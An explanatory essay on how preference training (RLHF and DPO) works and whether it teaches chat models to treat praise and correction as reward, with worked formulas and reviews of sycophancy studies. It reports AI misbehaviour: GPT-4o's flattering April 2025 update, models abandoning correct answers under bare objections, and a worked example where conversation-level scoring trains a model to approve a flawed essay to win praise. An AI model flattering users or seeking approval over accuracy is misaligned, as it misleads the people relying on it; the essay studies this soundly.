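# Whether Preference Training Teaches Language Models to Treat Praise and Correction as Reward

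## How preference training works, and why the model never reads its own reward

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Users often comment on a chatbot's work, saying "great job" after a good paragraph or "that's wrong" after a bad one. Before release, companies train the models on judgements of which answers people prefer. Does that training make a model treat praise like "great job" as a reward and change its behaviour to get more of it? Or does the model only continue the conversation in a likely way, or give particular replies to praise and complaints that it learned in training?

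Praise, correction, insults and a bare "no" are all *evaluative words*, meaning words used in the prompt or conversation to judge the model's work. In training, "reward" is a technical term for a number that software computes.

### From predicting text to comparing answers

Training starts with prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. After a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, the result is a *base model*. The probability it gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

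$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token, and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for the model as a rule for assigning probabilities, which reinforcement learning researchers call a "policy".

A base model has learned only to predict the next word, so it has no special tendency to answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) opens its chapter on later training with the limits of such a model. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, this time on good answers written by people or other models. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture by Nathan Lambert, illustrates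 the effect of chat training with the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The chat model Tülu 3 replies with a full sentence about George W. Bush and adds the dates of both terms.

Preference training comes after that. *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026), a set of slides from a Stanford course, gives the same order but adds a stage of training on more specialised text between the base model's main training and the fine-tuning. The best-known early account, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), describes how the company turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers to capture people's preferences, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement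 learning.

### The reward model and the two training objectives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a way to score answers without a person present. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Developers train a *reward model* on such pairs. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they usually build it by adding a small layer to a language model, and this layer outputs one number for the prompt and answer together.

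The pairs contain no numbers, only winners and losers. To get from one to the other, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, in which the chance that one item beats another depends on the gap between their scores. The reward model's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

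where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $r_\phi(x,y)$ the reward model's score, $\phi$ its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), $\mathcal{D}$ the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a gap in scores into a probability. Suppose the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.2. The reward model then gives the winner a 73% chance of winning, and the loss on that pair is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

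Lambert points out that only the difference between scores matters. Adding ten to every score would change nothing. A score of 0.8 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. OpenAI's team had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores to make the human-written examples average zero.

The next step is to train the language model against these scores. The RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

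This objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only the prompts, since the model writes the answers itself. The starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned one, stays fixed. The divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the model in training, and it is zero when the two models agree. The positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

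Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began from a known result, that the best possible model under the RLHF objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-reward answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and 7.4 times as likely when $\beta = 0.5$.

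One can also solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can easily calculate $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

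$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is short for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the answer is more likely than it was under the starting model and negative when it is less likely. The average is again over the comparisons in $\mathcal{D}$, and the other symbols are as above. An update on one pair raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The update is largest when the model has the pair in the wrong order and shrinks once it has the right order by a wide margin.

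### One answer, from prompt to update

In RLHF, a language model given the prompt "Why does ice float?" writes its full answer, token by token, before anything is scored. The reward model then takes the prompt and the finished answer as input and outputs a score, say 0.8. The training software subtracts a penalty for how far the language model has drifted from its starting version, then compares the result with the reward predicted by another network, the value function. The software then adjusts the language model's weights, making those tokens slightly more likely after that prompt if the result was above the prediction and slightly less likely if it was below.

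The next prompt, perhaps about income tax, contains neither the 0.8 nor the answer about ice. Ouyang and colleagues describe an environment that gives a prompt, receives a response, produces the reward and "ends the episode", so the model has no later turn in which it could use the score.

DPO does not use a reward score. Developers collect pairs of answers in advance, and the software runs both answers in each pair through the network. The label marking the preferred answer determines only which answer's probability goes up, and it is not part of the network's input.

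OpenAI's contractors were even further removed from the model, because they ranked answers to train the reward model, which then scored the answers in reinforcement learning. Companies can also use people's approval more directly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it after three days. Its early assessment was that the clicks and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' approval was therefore reward in the strict sense, and it probably made the model's behaviour worse, but it did so by changing the weights. Nothing in OpenAI's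 account connects the clicks, which were used as training data, to praise typed into a conversation, such as "great job".

### Selection, and systems that do receive rewards

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) argues that a model never receives reward the way a dog receives a biscuit for sitting, though Ringer admits to having once thought about reinforcement learning that way. In training, the model acts, a reward function rates the actions, and gradient descent (the method that adjusts the weights a little at a time) makes the good actions more likely next time. Ringer asks the reader to imagine, for the sake of argument, that the model is conscious. It would wake with no memories, do some things and pass out, then wake again with slightly different inclinations, without ever getting a biscuit. Ringer instead compares training to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds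 only from those that do.

An example in the same post shows why the difference matters. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. This is odd if we think of the agent as wanting its reward, but not if reward only selects behaviour, because going right had earned exactly as much during training as going to the coin.

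The breeding comparison goes too far because training reshapes a single network in small steps rather than selecting from many finished ones, and what it can reach depends on the network it starts with. A model can also learn information through its weights rather than its input. A language model can name the capital of France only because earlier training changed its weights, and we still say that it knows the answer. But the sentence about Paris was text that the model had to predict, while the score of 0.8 was not. An update based on that score makes the model more likely to write such answers, but leaves no obvious record that they scored well.

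Ringer was restating an argument by Alex Turner, who is more careful about what could still go wrong. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if they were already there and helped to produce the action. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to one family of algorithms, which includes the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Turner also concedes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways the essay does not analyse. This concession matters a great deal for chat models, because a base model has already processed a lot of text about praise, scolding and reward before its first output is scored, so it may already have the relevant associations for training to strengthen.

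The philosopher Patrick Butlin describes the same mechanism while asking whether an AI system could have experiences that feel good or bad. In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, he considers a network that "receives" a reward in ordinary training. The weights change after the forward pass, the single run of computation that turns input into output, so the reward makes no difference to how the network processed that input. Assuming that any experience of the input as good or bad would have to arise during the forward pass, Butlin concludes that the reward can't produce one. In his slides, he credits the short form, "Models don't see reward", to the researcher Andy Han.

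Butlin makes an exception for systems that have rewards in their input, such as those produced by algorithm distillation. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin and colleagues (2022) recorded the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning agents. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the history so far. Because the agents in those histories kept improving, accurate prediction required the transformer to produce actions a little better than the ones it had just been given. On new tasks, it improved from its own record of attempts and rewards while its weights stayed frozen, so the rewards in its input affected what it did next.

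*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes an older design that uses reward in two ways. The agent's input at each step includes its previous action and the reward that followed, and a separate procedure uses the same reward to adjust the agent's weights. After enough training, the agent can learn a new task with its weights held constant, using only the reward in its input.

When a user types "great job", the message reaches a chat model by the first of those routes, as input. Ordinary RLHF lacks the other half of the 2016 design, a guarantee that this input matches the quantity that tunes the weights. The reward model scores an answer and the episode ends, with no user message praising the answer in proportion to its score. Praise can therefore stand for reward only indirectly. The model might carry over an association between the two from its original training text, acquire one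 from training conversations that already contain feedback, or use rewards written into a prompt much as the distilled transformer does.

### Two meanings of "implicit reward"

The full title of the DPO paper ends with the claim that your language model is "secretly a reward model", which can look like an answer to the whole question. It concerns something else. In that literature the *implicit reward* of an answer is

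$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of preference training. Anyone who has both sets of weights can calculate it. The chat model doesn't need it to write an answer, and couldn't get it from its own probabilities alone, since the formula also requires those of the starting model.

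A model can also have an accurate implicit reward and still be unable to produce the answers that reward favours. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the preferred route visited every point once and returned to its start. On new examples, the model's implicit reward ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, but the model produced no correct routes when asked to generate them.

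In the other sense, the one at issue with praise, a word in the prompt *functions* as a reward if the model changes what it does to get more of it. DPO's formula doesn't support the idea that praise works this way. By the time the model replies to "great job", those words are part of the prompt $x$, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any quantity that depends on $x$ alone to the reward leaves both the preferences and the best model unchanged. The loss compares two answers to the same prompt and has no term for whether a prompt with a compliment is better than one with a complaint. The implicit reward can be high for a careful fix after "that's wrong" and low for a gushing thank-you after "great job".

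## Three explanations of a model's response to praise, and what each predicts

Suppose a chatbot gives better answers after "Excellent!" than after "That's wrong". Its training could have produced that pattern in at least three ways.

The *text-prediction explanation* is that good answers usually follow praise in the text the model learned from, so the model is likely to follow praise with a good answer too. The *learned-response explanation* is that preference training taught the model particular replies to particular comments, such as an apology and a new answer after a complaint, with no general link to reward. The *reward-signal explanation*, the only one in which praise functions as a reward, is that the model treats the comment as a measure of its success and changes its behaviour to get more praise or less correction.

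### Praise as a clue about the speaker

Experts and beginners write differently, so a network that predicts text well has to infer what sort of person is probably writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, A, some believe another set, B, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles, each by a single writer, without labels for who wrote what. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of writer from the network's internal state 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average over articles by writers who believe A, it produced statements from A 89% of the time.

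The network has no consistent opinions about its toy world, since one article it writes may contradict the next. This is the idea behind calling a language model a *simulator*. The network can continue the text of many different speakers, and beliefs and aims belong to those speakers (the *simulacra*) rather than to the network. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only makes sure that each answer fits the earlier ones, so fewer objects remain possible after each answer. A chatbot likewise starts with many possible characters, and each turn of the conversation leaves fewer. When a user praises the chatbot, the characters that remain are mostly ones who would have earned the praise.

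An invented case gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Half of all transcripts in the training text have an expert answerer, who gives good answers 90% of the time, and half have a weak one, who manages 50%. With no comment from the user, the next answer is good with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$. Suppose "Excellent!" follows 60% of the expert's answers and 20% of the weak answerer's. Bayes' rule then gives

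$$P(\text{expert} \mid \text{"Excellent!"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

and the chance of a good next answer rises to $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. If "That's wrong" follows 10% of the expert's answers and 40% of the weak answerer's, hearing it cuts the probability of an expert to 0.2 and the chance of a good answer to 58%. A model that predicted this text perfectly would therefore do better after praise and worse after criticism, although no reward appears anywhere in the calculation. A second "Excellent!" would take it to 86%, assuming the comments are independent once we know who is answering. No amount of praise could take it past 90%, because all that praise can do here is establish that the expert is speaking.

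But the direction of the effect depends on the text. Suppose weak answerers check their work after hearing "That's wrong", so that 85% of their next answers are good. Criticism then raises the overall chance of a good answer to 86%, which is higher than after a single "Excellent!". The web surely contains both patterns, so the text-prediction explanation is compatible with either result. An experimenter has to give the same conversation to the base model to find out which result the explanation predicts.

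There is decent evidence that prediction alone can make a network sensitive to approval and disapproval. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit came to indicate with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit high or low controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

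Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the simulator view to current chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that later training picks out one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can play, and then refines it. As evidence, they mention that assistants often appear frustrated when struggling with a task, though nobody explicitly trained them to. If an assistant seems to perk up after a compliment, that behavior could also come from the characters the base model can play.

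### A reply that training taught

Preference training can also teach a reply directly. If raters tend to like an apology and a fresh answer after a complaint, training makes that sequence more likely, without the model needing a general notion of success. Such a habit should appear even where it makes no sense.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found something close to that. They gave open models multiple-choice questions and measured how firmly a model held its answer by the gap in log-probability between that answer and the alternative. When the user suggested a wrong option before the question ("I think the answer is X"), models rarely gave up their firmest answers. When the user said the same thing after the model had answered, the released OLMo-2 model switched on every question in its firmest fifth, and the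 released Mistral and Llama models switched on nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because someone weighing evidence would switch less often when more certain. Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. These differences between companies' training recipes fit the learned-response explanation better than they fit a common inheritance from web text.

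Post-training, the stages after a base model's main training, may also be the stronger influence. The commenter evhub argues this in a reply to nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025), an essay on the assistant character. Evhub's toy model has two possible characters, one good and one bad. Adding discussion of misbehaving AI to the original training text might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training applies pressure many orders of magnitude greater. These figures are guesses, and the comment is about AI misbehaviour, but the reasoning would apply equally to a character's reaction to praise.

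### A general measure of success

The prompts used in preference training have little in common except that somebody judged the answers. A model could score well on them by learning a separate habit for each kind of prompt, or by learning one general procedure of working out what a particular reader approves of and supplying it. The general procedure would have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, and the user's comments are the most direct evidence it could use. Base models are trained on many descriptions of people working for praise, and Laskin and colleagues' transformer shows that a network can improve by using rewards in its input. If training scores the later answers in a conversation, a model that does more of what the user praised will tend to score higher.

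This is a better argument that models learn to *use* praise than that they learn to *seek* it. Repeating what a user liked raises the score of the next answer. Writing an answer to get praise later raises the score only if the score depends on the user's later reaction, and in OpenAI's InstructGPT training the episode ended with the answer, before the user could react. Suppose a user praises a joke and then asks how much tax they owe. A model that uses praise as evidence of what the user likes might add another joke, while one that seeks praise might also play down the size of the bill.

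The reward-signal and text-prediction explanations can predict the same behavior. Novels and forums contain many people who work hard for approval, and a base model continuing such a person's text will act as though praise were a reward. Marks and colleagues' account allows for an Assistant of this type. In that case, no single conversation could settle which explanation is right. Researchers would have to find out where the tendency came from and what further training would change it.

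### Corrections also carry information

A user who says "That's wrong" is judging the answer but also giving evidence about which option is correct, and a model might respond only to the evidence. Suppose a model gives option B a 70% chance of being right and A, C and D 10% each, and suppose users object to 90% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, B falls to 34% and the others rise to 22% each, so the model should be much less sure but still answer B. If there are only two options, starting at 70% and 30%, the same objection leaves B at 34% and the other option at 66%, so the model should switch. Text prediction, learned replies and reward-seeking all allow for that switch, but so does ordinary reasoning from evidence. In Yao and colleagues' tests, base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. They did so less reliably on a dataset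 with two-option questions, which this effect may explain.

Praise has the same problem in a milder form. "Great job" after a short answer suggests that this user likes short answers.

Experimenters can remove much of the information. The barest objection Yao and colleagues used was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", with no argument or alternative answer. They compared it with "I think the answer is X" and with a neutral follow-up, "Please give your final answer", which shows how often a model changes its answer merely because it was asked again. Another control placed "One of the listed options is X" before the question. This gives no reason to think X is correct, yet it produced at least half the shift that a professor's endorsement did, and in some models all of it. The apparent effect of the endorsement therefore comes largely from mentioning an option's letter.

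The information that praise carries probably doesn't account for all of a model's response to it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Atwell and colleagues, who used a Bayesian framework to argue that rational belief updating does not fully explain sycophancy.

### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

| Test | Text prediction | Learned response | Reward signal |
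|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same conversation to a base model and its preference-trained version | Both respond in much the same way | The trained version responds far more strongly | The trained version responds far more strongly |
| Remove task information from the judgement | Some effect remains, because tone still hints at who is speaking | The trained reply remains | Some effect remains |
| Flip the judgement: praise bad answers, criticise good ones | Praise still goes with better answers, if it usually does in text | The usual reply to the words, deserved or not | Answers drift toward whatever earned praise, so they get worse |
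| Pair a nonsense word with reward in training, then use it in a prompt | No effect | An effect only in conversations like those in training | The word works like praise, on new tasks too |
| Look for carry-over to an unrelated task | Yes, since a competent speaker is often competent at other things | Little or none | Yes, wherever the model can do something to earn praise |
| Use further training to change what praise predicts | Little change | A change only in the kind of conversation retrained | A change everywhere, as praise no longer measures success |

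Comparing a base model with its preference-trained version can distinguish text prediction from the other two explanations, but it can't distinguish a learned response from a reward signal. If the effect of praise or correction carries over to unrelated tasks, that counts against a learned response but not against the other two. Removing information from the judgement doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, but an experiment that skips this step may only measure how a model handles evidence.

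Flipped judgements should single out a reward signal, but if a prompt contains many examples of bad answers earning praise, a good text predictor may also continue the pattern, much as the distilled transformer continued a record of improving play. Running the same prompt on the base model would show how much of the drift comes from this. The last test in the table depends on how the experimenter changes the meaning of "great job". A sentence in the prompt saying that the phrase now marks a failure would affect a text predictor too, because text that follows such a sentence is usually consistent with it. Changing the meaning through further training avoids that problem, and the test then distinguishes a reward signal from the other two explanations.

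A nonsense word has no meaning in ordinary text, so any effect it has must come from the later training. In that training, the word has to follow answers that scored well, and the conversation has to continue, with later answers scored by the same standard. Otherwise the updates have nothing to connect the word to. Training must also never require the network to predict the word, because then the text-prediction explanation would predict an effect too.

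### Does flattery come from text or from training?

Researchers have compared base and trained models mostly to find the source of sycophancy, and for several years they got conflicting answers. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that models with no RLHF did so about as much as models with a lot of it. The blogger nostalgebraist was puzzled that a base model would so reliably predict that an unknown "Assistant" shared the user's views. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found that they agreed with the user only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Two of OpenAI's later, instruction-trained models were clearly sycophantic. One reader replied that a base model's behaviour probably depends on the prompt,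 since people agree a lot on some websites and argue on others.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue for the training explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For prompts in which a user states a false belief, they generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing among more answers increased sycophancy where agreement scored higher and reduced it where correction did. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 also fits this account. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users liked it in comparison trials and OpenAI released it.

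Yang and colleagues dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. Scores on a test of flattery in response to requests for personal advice rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then changed them by at most four points. Across three tests and three families, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't involve anyone's approval.

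These results conflict less than they appear to. If reward models favour agreement on 30–40% of prompts, they favour correction on most of the rest, so the average effect of training could easily be small or go in either direction. Yang and colleagues also found that, judging by the model's internal activations, the preferred answers in all three families' preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. Preference data therefore seem to push models toward sycophancy, but most of the sycophancy is already present before preference training.

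Yao and colleagues offer a more basic reason for the disagreement: researchers were using one name for two behaviours. They followed 13 checkpoints from five families. Every base model already deferred to claims inside the prompt, and base models ranked sources much as the models trained from them did, with a professor above an unreliable stranger. The second behaviour was giving way when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason. Four base models could be compared across stages, and the three that were measurable on this test mostly kept their answers. The trained models gave way more often at every level of certainty. Perez and colleagues had measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt, whereas many of the studies blaming training had measured giving way in conversation.

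Counting changed answers causes trouble of its own. Yao and colleagues define the *gap* as the lead of a model's answer over the suggested one, in log-probability, and the *push* as the amount of that lead a suggestion removes:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its original answer's lead over that suggestion. If the push is 2, a base model with a lead of 1 will switch and a trained model with a lead of 5 will not, even though the suggestion moved both equally. Later training multiplied such leads by two to twenty, so trained models could look more independent without giving the user's opinion any less weight.

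Yang and colleagues' base models gave up correct answers 59–78% of the time under pressure, far more often than Yao and colleagues' did when a user merely objected. The discrepancy is probably because Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, which gave the models much more reason to change their answers.

A clear jump between training stages can still be hard to interpret. Yao and colleagues found that Tülu 3 yielded most readily to an unsupported objection after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO then reduced the tendency. Fine-tuning uses no reward, so this seems to support the imitation explanation. But preference-trained chatbots wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning examples. Base models may have a similar problem. In a comment on *the void*, janus points out that text from earlier chatbots strongly influences the models trained on it. A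 habit could therefore begin in one company's preference training and reach another company's model through prediction alone. Yang and colleagues could not check for this in their fine-tuning data, because the companies behind those chatbots have not published their training recipes.

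## How preference training can teach a response to praise and correction

Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly and the user replies, "No, that's wrong." The whole exchange, complaint included, is now the prompt $x$ for the model's next answer, and preference training handles it like any other prompt. Leaving out the number $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one, the best possible model under the RLHF objective is

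$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This formula is enough to show how a model could come to give way to complaints without treating them as reward.

### A correct answer meets a complaint

Let the model have only two options, keeping its answer or giving way. The starting model keeps its answer 70% of the time and gives way 30% of the time. Raters tend to like a model that accepts a complaint, so giving way scores 1 and holding firm scores 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means raters pick the answer that gives way in 73% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.5$,

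$$\pi^*(\text{give way}\mid x) = \frac{0.3\,e^{1/0.5}}{0.3\,e^{1/0.5} + 0.7\,e^{0/0.5}} = \frac{2.22}{2.92} \approx 0.76$$

After training with $\beta = 0.5$, the model gives way about 76% of the time. A heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\beta = 1$, would lower this to 54%. If raters had instead preferred firmness by the same margin, the model trained with $\beta = 0.5$ would give way about 5% of the time.

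The result also depends on the starting model. A model that initially gave way only 1% of the time would end up at 7% under the same rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that one factor in the change in any yes-or-no behaviour is the starting chance of doing it multiplied by the starting chance of not doing it. This factor is close to zero when the starting model nearly always does the same thing.

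This calculation gives the model no reason to want praise or avoid complaints. In this simplest form of the learned-response explanation, the complaint is only context for the answer that follows, and the score applies to that answer. If raters preferred the model to give way after "No, that's wrong" and stand firm after "I disagree", the optimal model would respond differently to each.

### Why a praising prompt earns nothing extra

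Perhaps raters are also happier with any conversation in which the user has said "great job". Let $c(x)$ be a bonus that depends only on the prompt, so that every answer after "great job" gets the same extra amount. The Bradley–Terry probability that one answer beats another is then

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The bonus disappears, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't reveal it. Suppose a developer put it into the reward by hand. The optimum would still be the same:

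$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The training software also removes the bonus. In RLHF with a value function, the software subtracts a prediction of the reward, and a good prediction already includes any bonus that comes with the prompt. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative, samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward, which removes the bonus exactly. A value function could well learn that prompts containing praise tend to get high scores, but when it is a separate network, as in the example about ice, the chat model has no access to its predictions.

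The proof treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one complaint will therefore affect the replies to other complaints, and could strengthen a general estimate of how pleased the user is if that estimate helps the model choose between answers. So the cancellation rules out only one direct way of learning a general response to approval, in which the model learns that being praised is worth more than being criticised.

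This limit remains in ordinary data collection, even for long conversations. According to Lambert, raters normally compare answers only at the last turn. Sometimes they judge every turn, and the conversation continues from the answer they chose. Developers can then split the conversation into several prompts, each with its own answer, but the software leaves the earlier turns out of the loss. Suppose a user replies "great job" to the first answer, and raters then compare candidates for the second. The update changes the probability of the second answer but does not reinforce the first for receiving the compliment.

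### When an earlier reply gets credit for the user's reaction

Scoring a whole conversation removes this limit. The second prompt $x_2$ contains the first prompt, the model's first answer $y_1$ and the user's reaction, so a bonus for praise now depends partly on something the model did. The expected score of the conversation, given the first answer, is

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid x_1,y_1] = r(x_1,y_1) + \mathbb{E}\big[c(x_2) + r(x_2,y_2)\mid x_1,y_1\big]$$

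The bonus $c(x_2)$ still cancels when the model chooses its second answer, because the user has already reacted by then, but not when the model chooses its first.

In an invented example, a user asks whether an essay is ready to hand in, and the model can either say yes or point out a flaw. Before training, it gives each answer 50% of the time, and both answers score the same on their own. Praise from the user adds one point to the conversation's score, and a complaint subtracts one. Saying yes brings praise 80% of the time and a complaint 20%, for an average of 0.6. Pointing out the flaw brings praise 40% of the time and a complaint 60%, for an average of −0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$ and everything after the user's reaction equal, training leads the model to say yes 83% of the time. If developers scored only the model's first answer, it would still say yes 50% of the time.

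A model could learn this too as a collection of habits, or it could learn to predict the user's reaction and choose its answer based on that prediction. The reward-signal explanation is therefore more plausible under whole-conversation scoring, which creates a training pressure to *seek* praise that single-answer scoring does not.

*A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (January 2025) describes an early method of this type by Shani and colleagues (2024), which learns from preferences between entire conversations and accounts for the long-term effects of each reply. *InterMT* (2025) distinguishes a reward model for single turns from one that compares complete conversations starting from the same question. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations is often impractical.

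Many researchers therefore use a second language model to play the user. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating the conversations it might lead to. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler rule for multi-turn GRPO, which gives the final score to every earlier response. Under this rule, a clumsy question gets the same credit as the later apology that rescued the conversation.

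In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this using the user's reactions. They used a simulated customer to train customer-service agents that could look up and change records as well as talk. Each time the customer spoke, the simulator also produced a hidden label for what the customer was doing. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying a detail the agent had asked for counted as +1. Challenging a solution, asking for clarification or changing the goal counted as −1, and vague replies counted as 0. The training software compared each label with those at the same point in other attempts at the task and credited the result to whatever the agent had done since the customer's previous message. It added this credit to the usual credit for completing the task, with a weight of at most 0.5.

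Compared with training on task completion alone, average success across nine sets of customer-service tasks rose by 5.9 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and by 10.2 points for one with 14 billion. The largest gains were in telecom support, which was not part of the reinforcement learning. On one telecom test, the larger model's success rate rose from 26% to 84%. Zhao and colleagues also ran the smaller model with reactions randomly counted as positive or negative, and with each reaction credited to the wrong stretch of conversation. Both changes eliminated the gain, so the meaning and timing of the reactions mattered.

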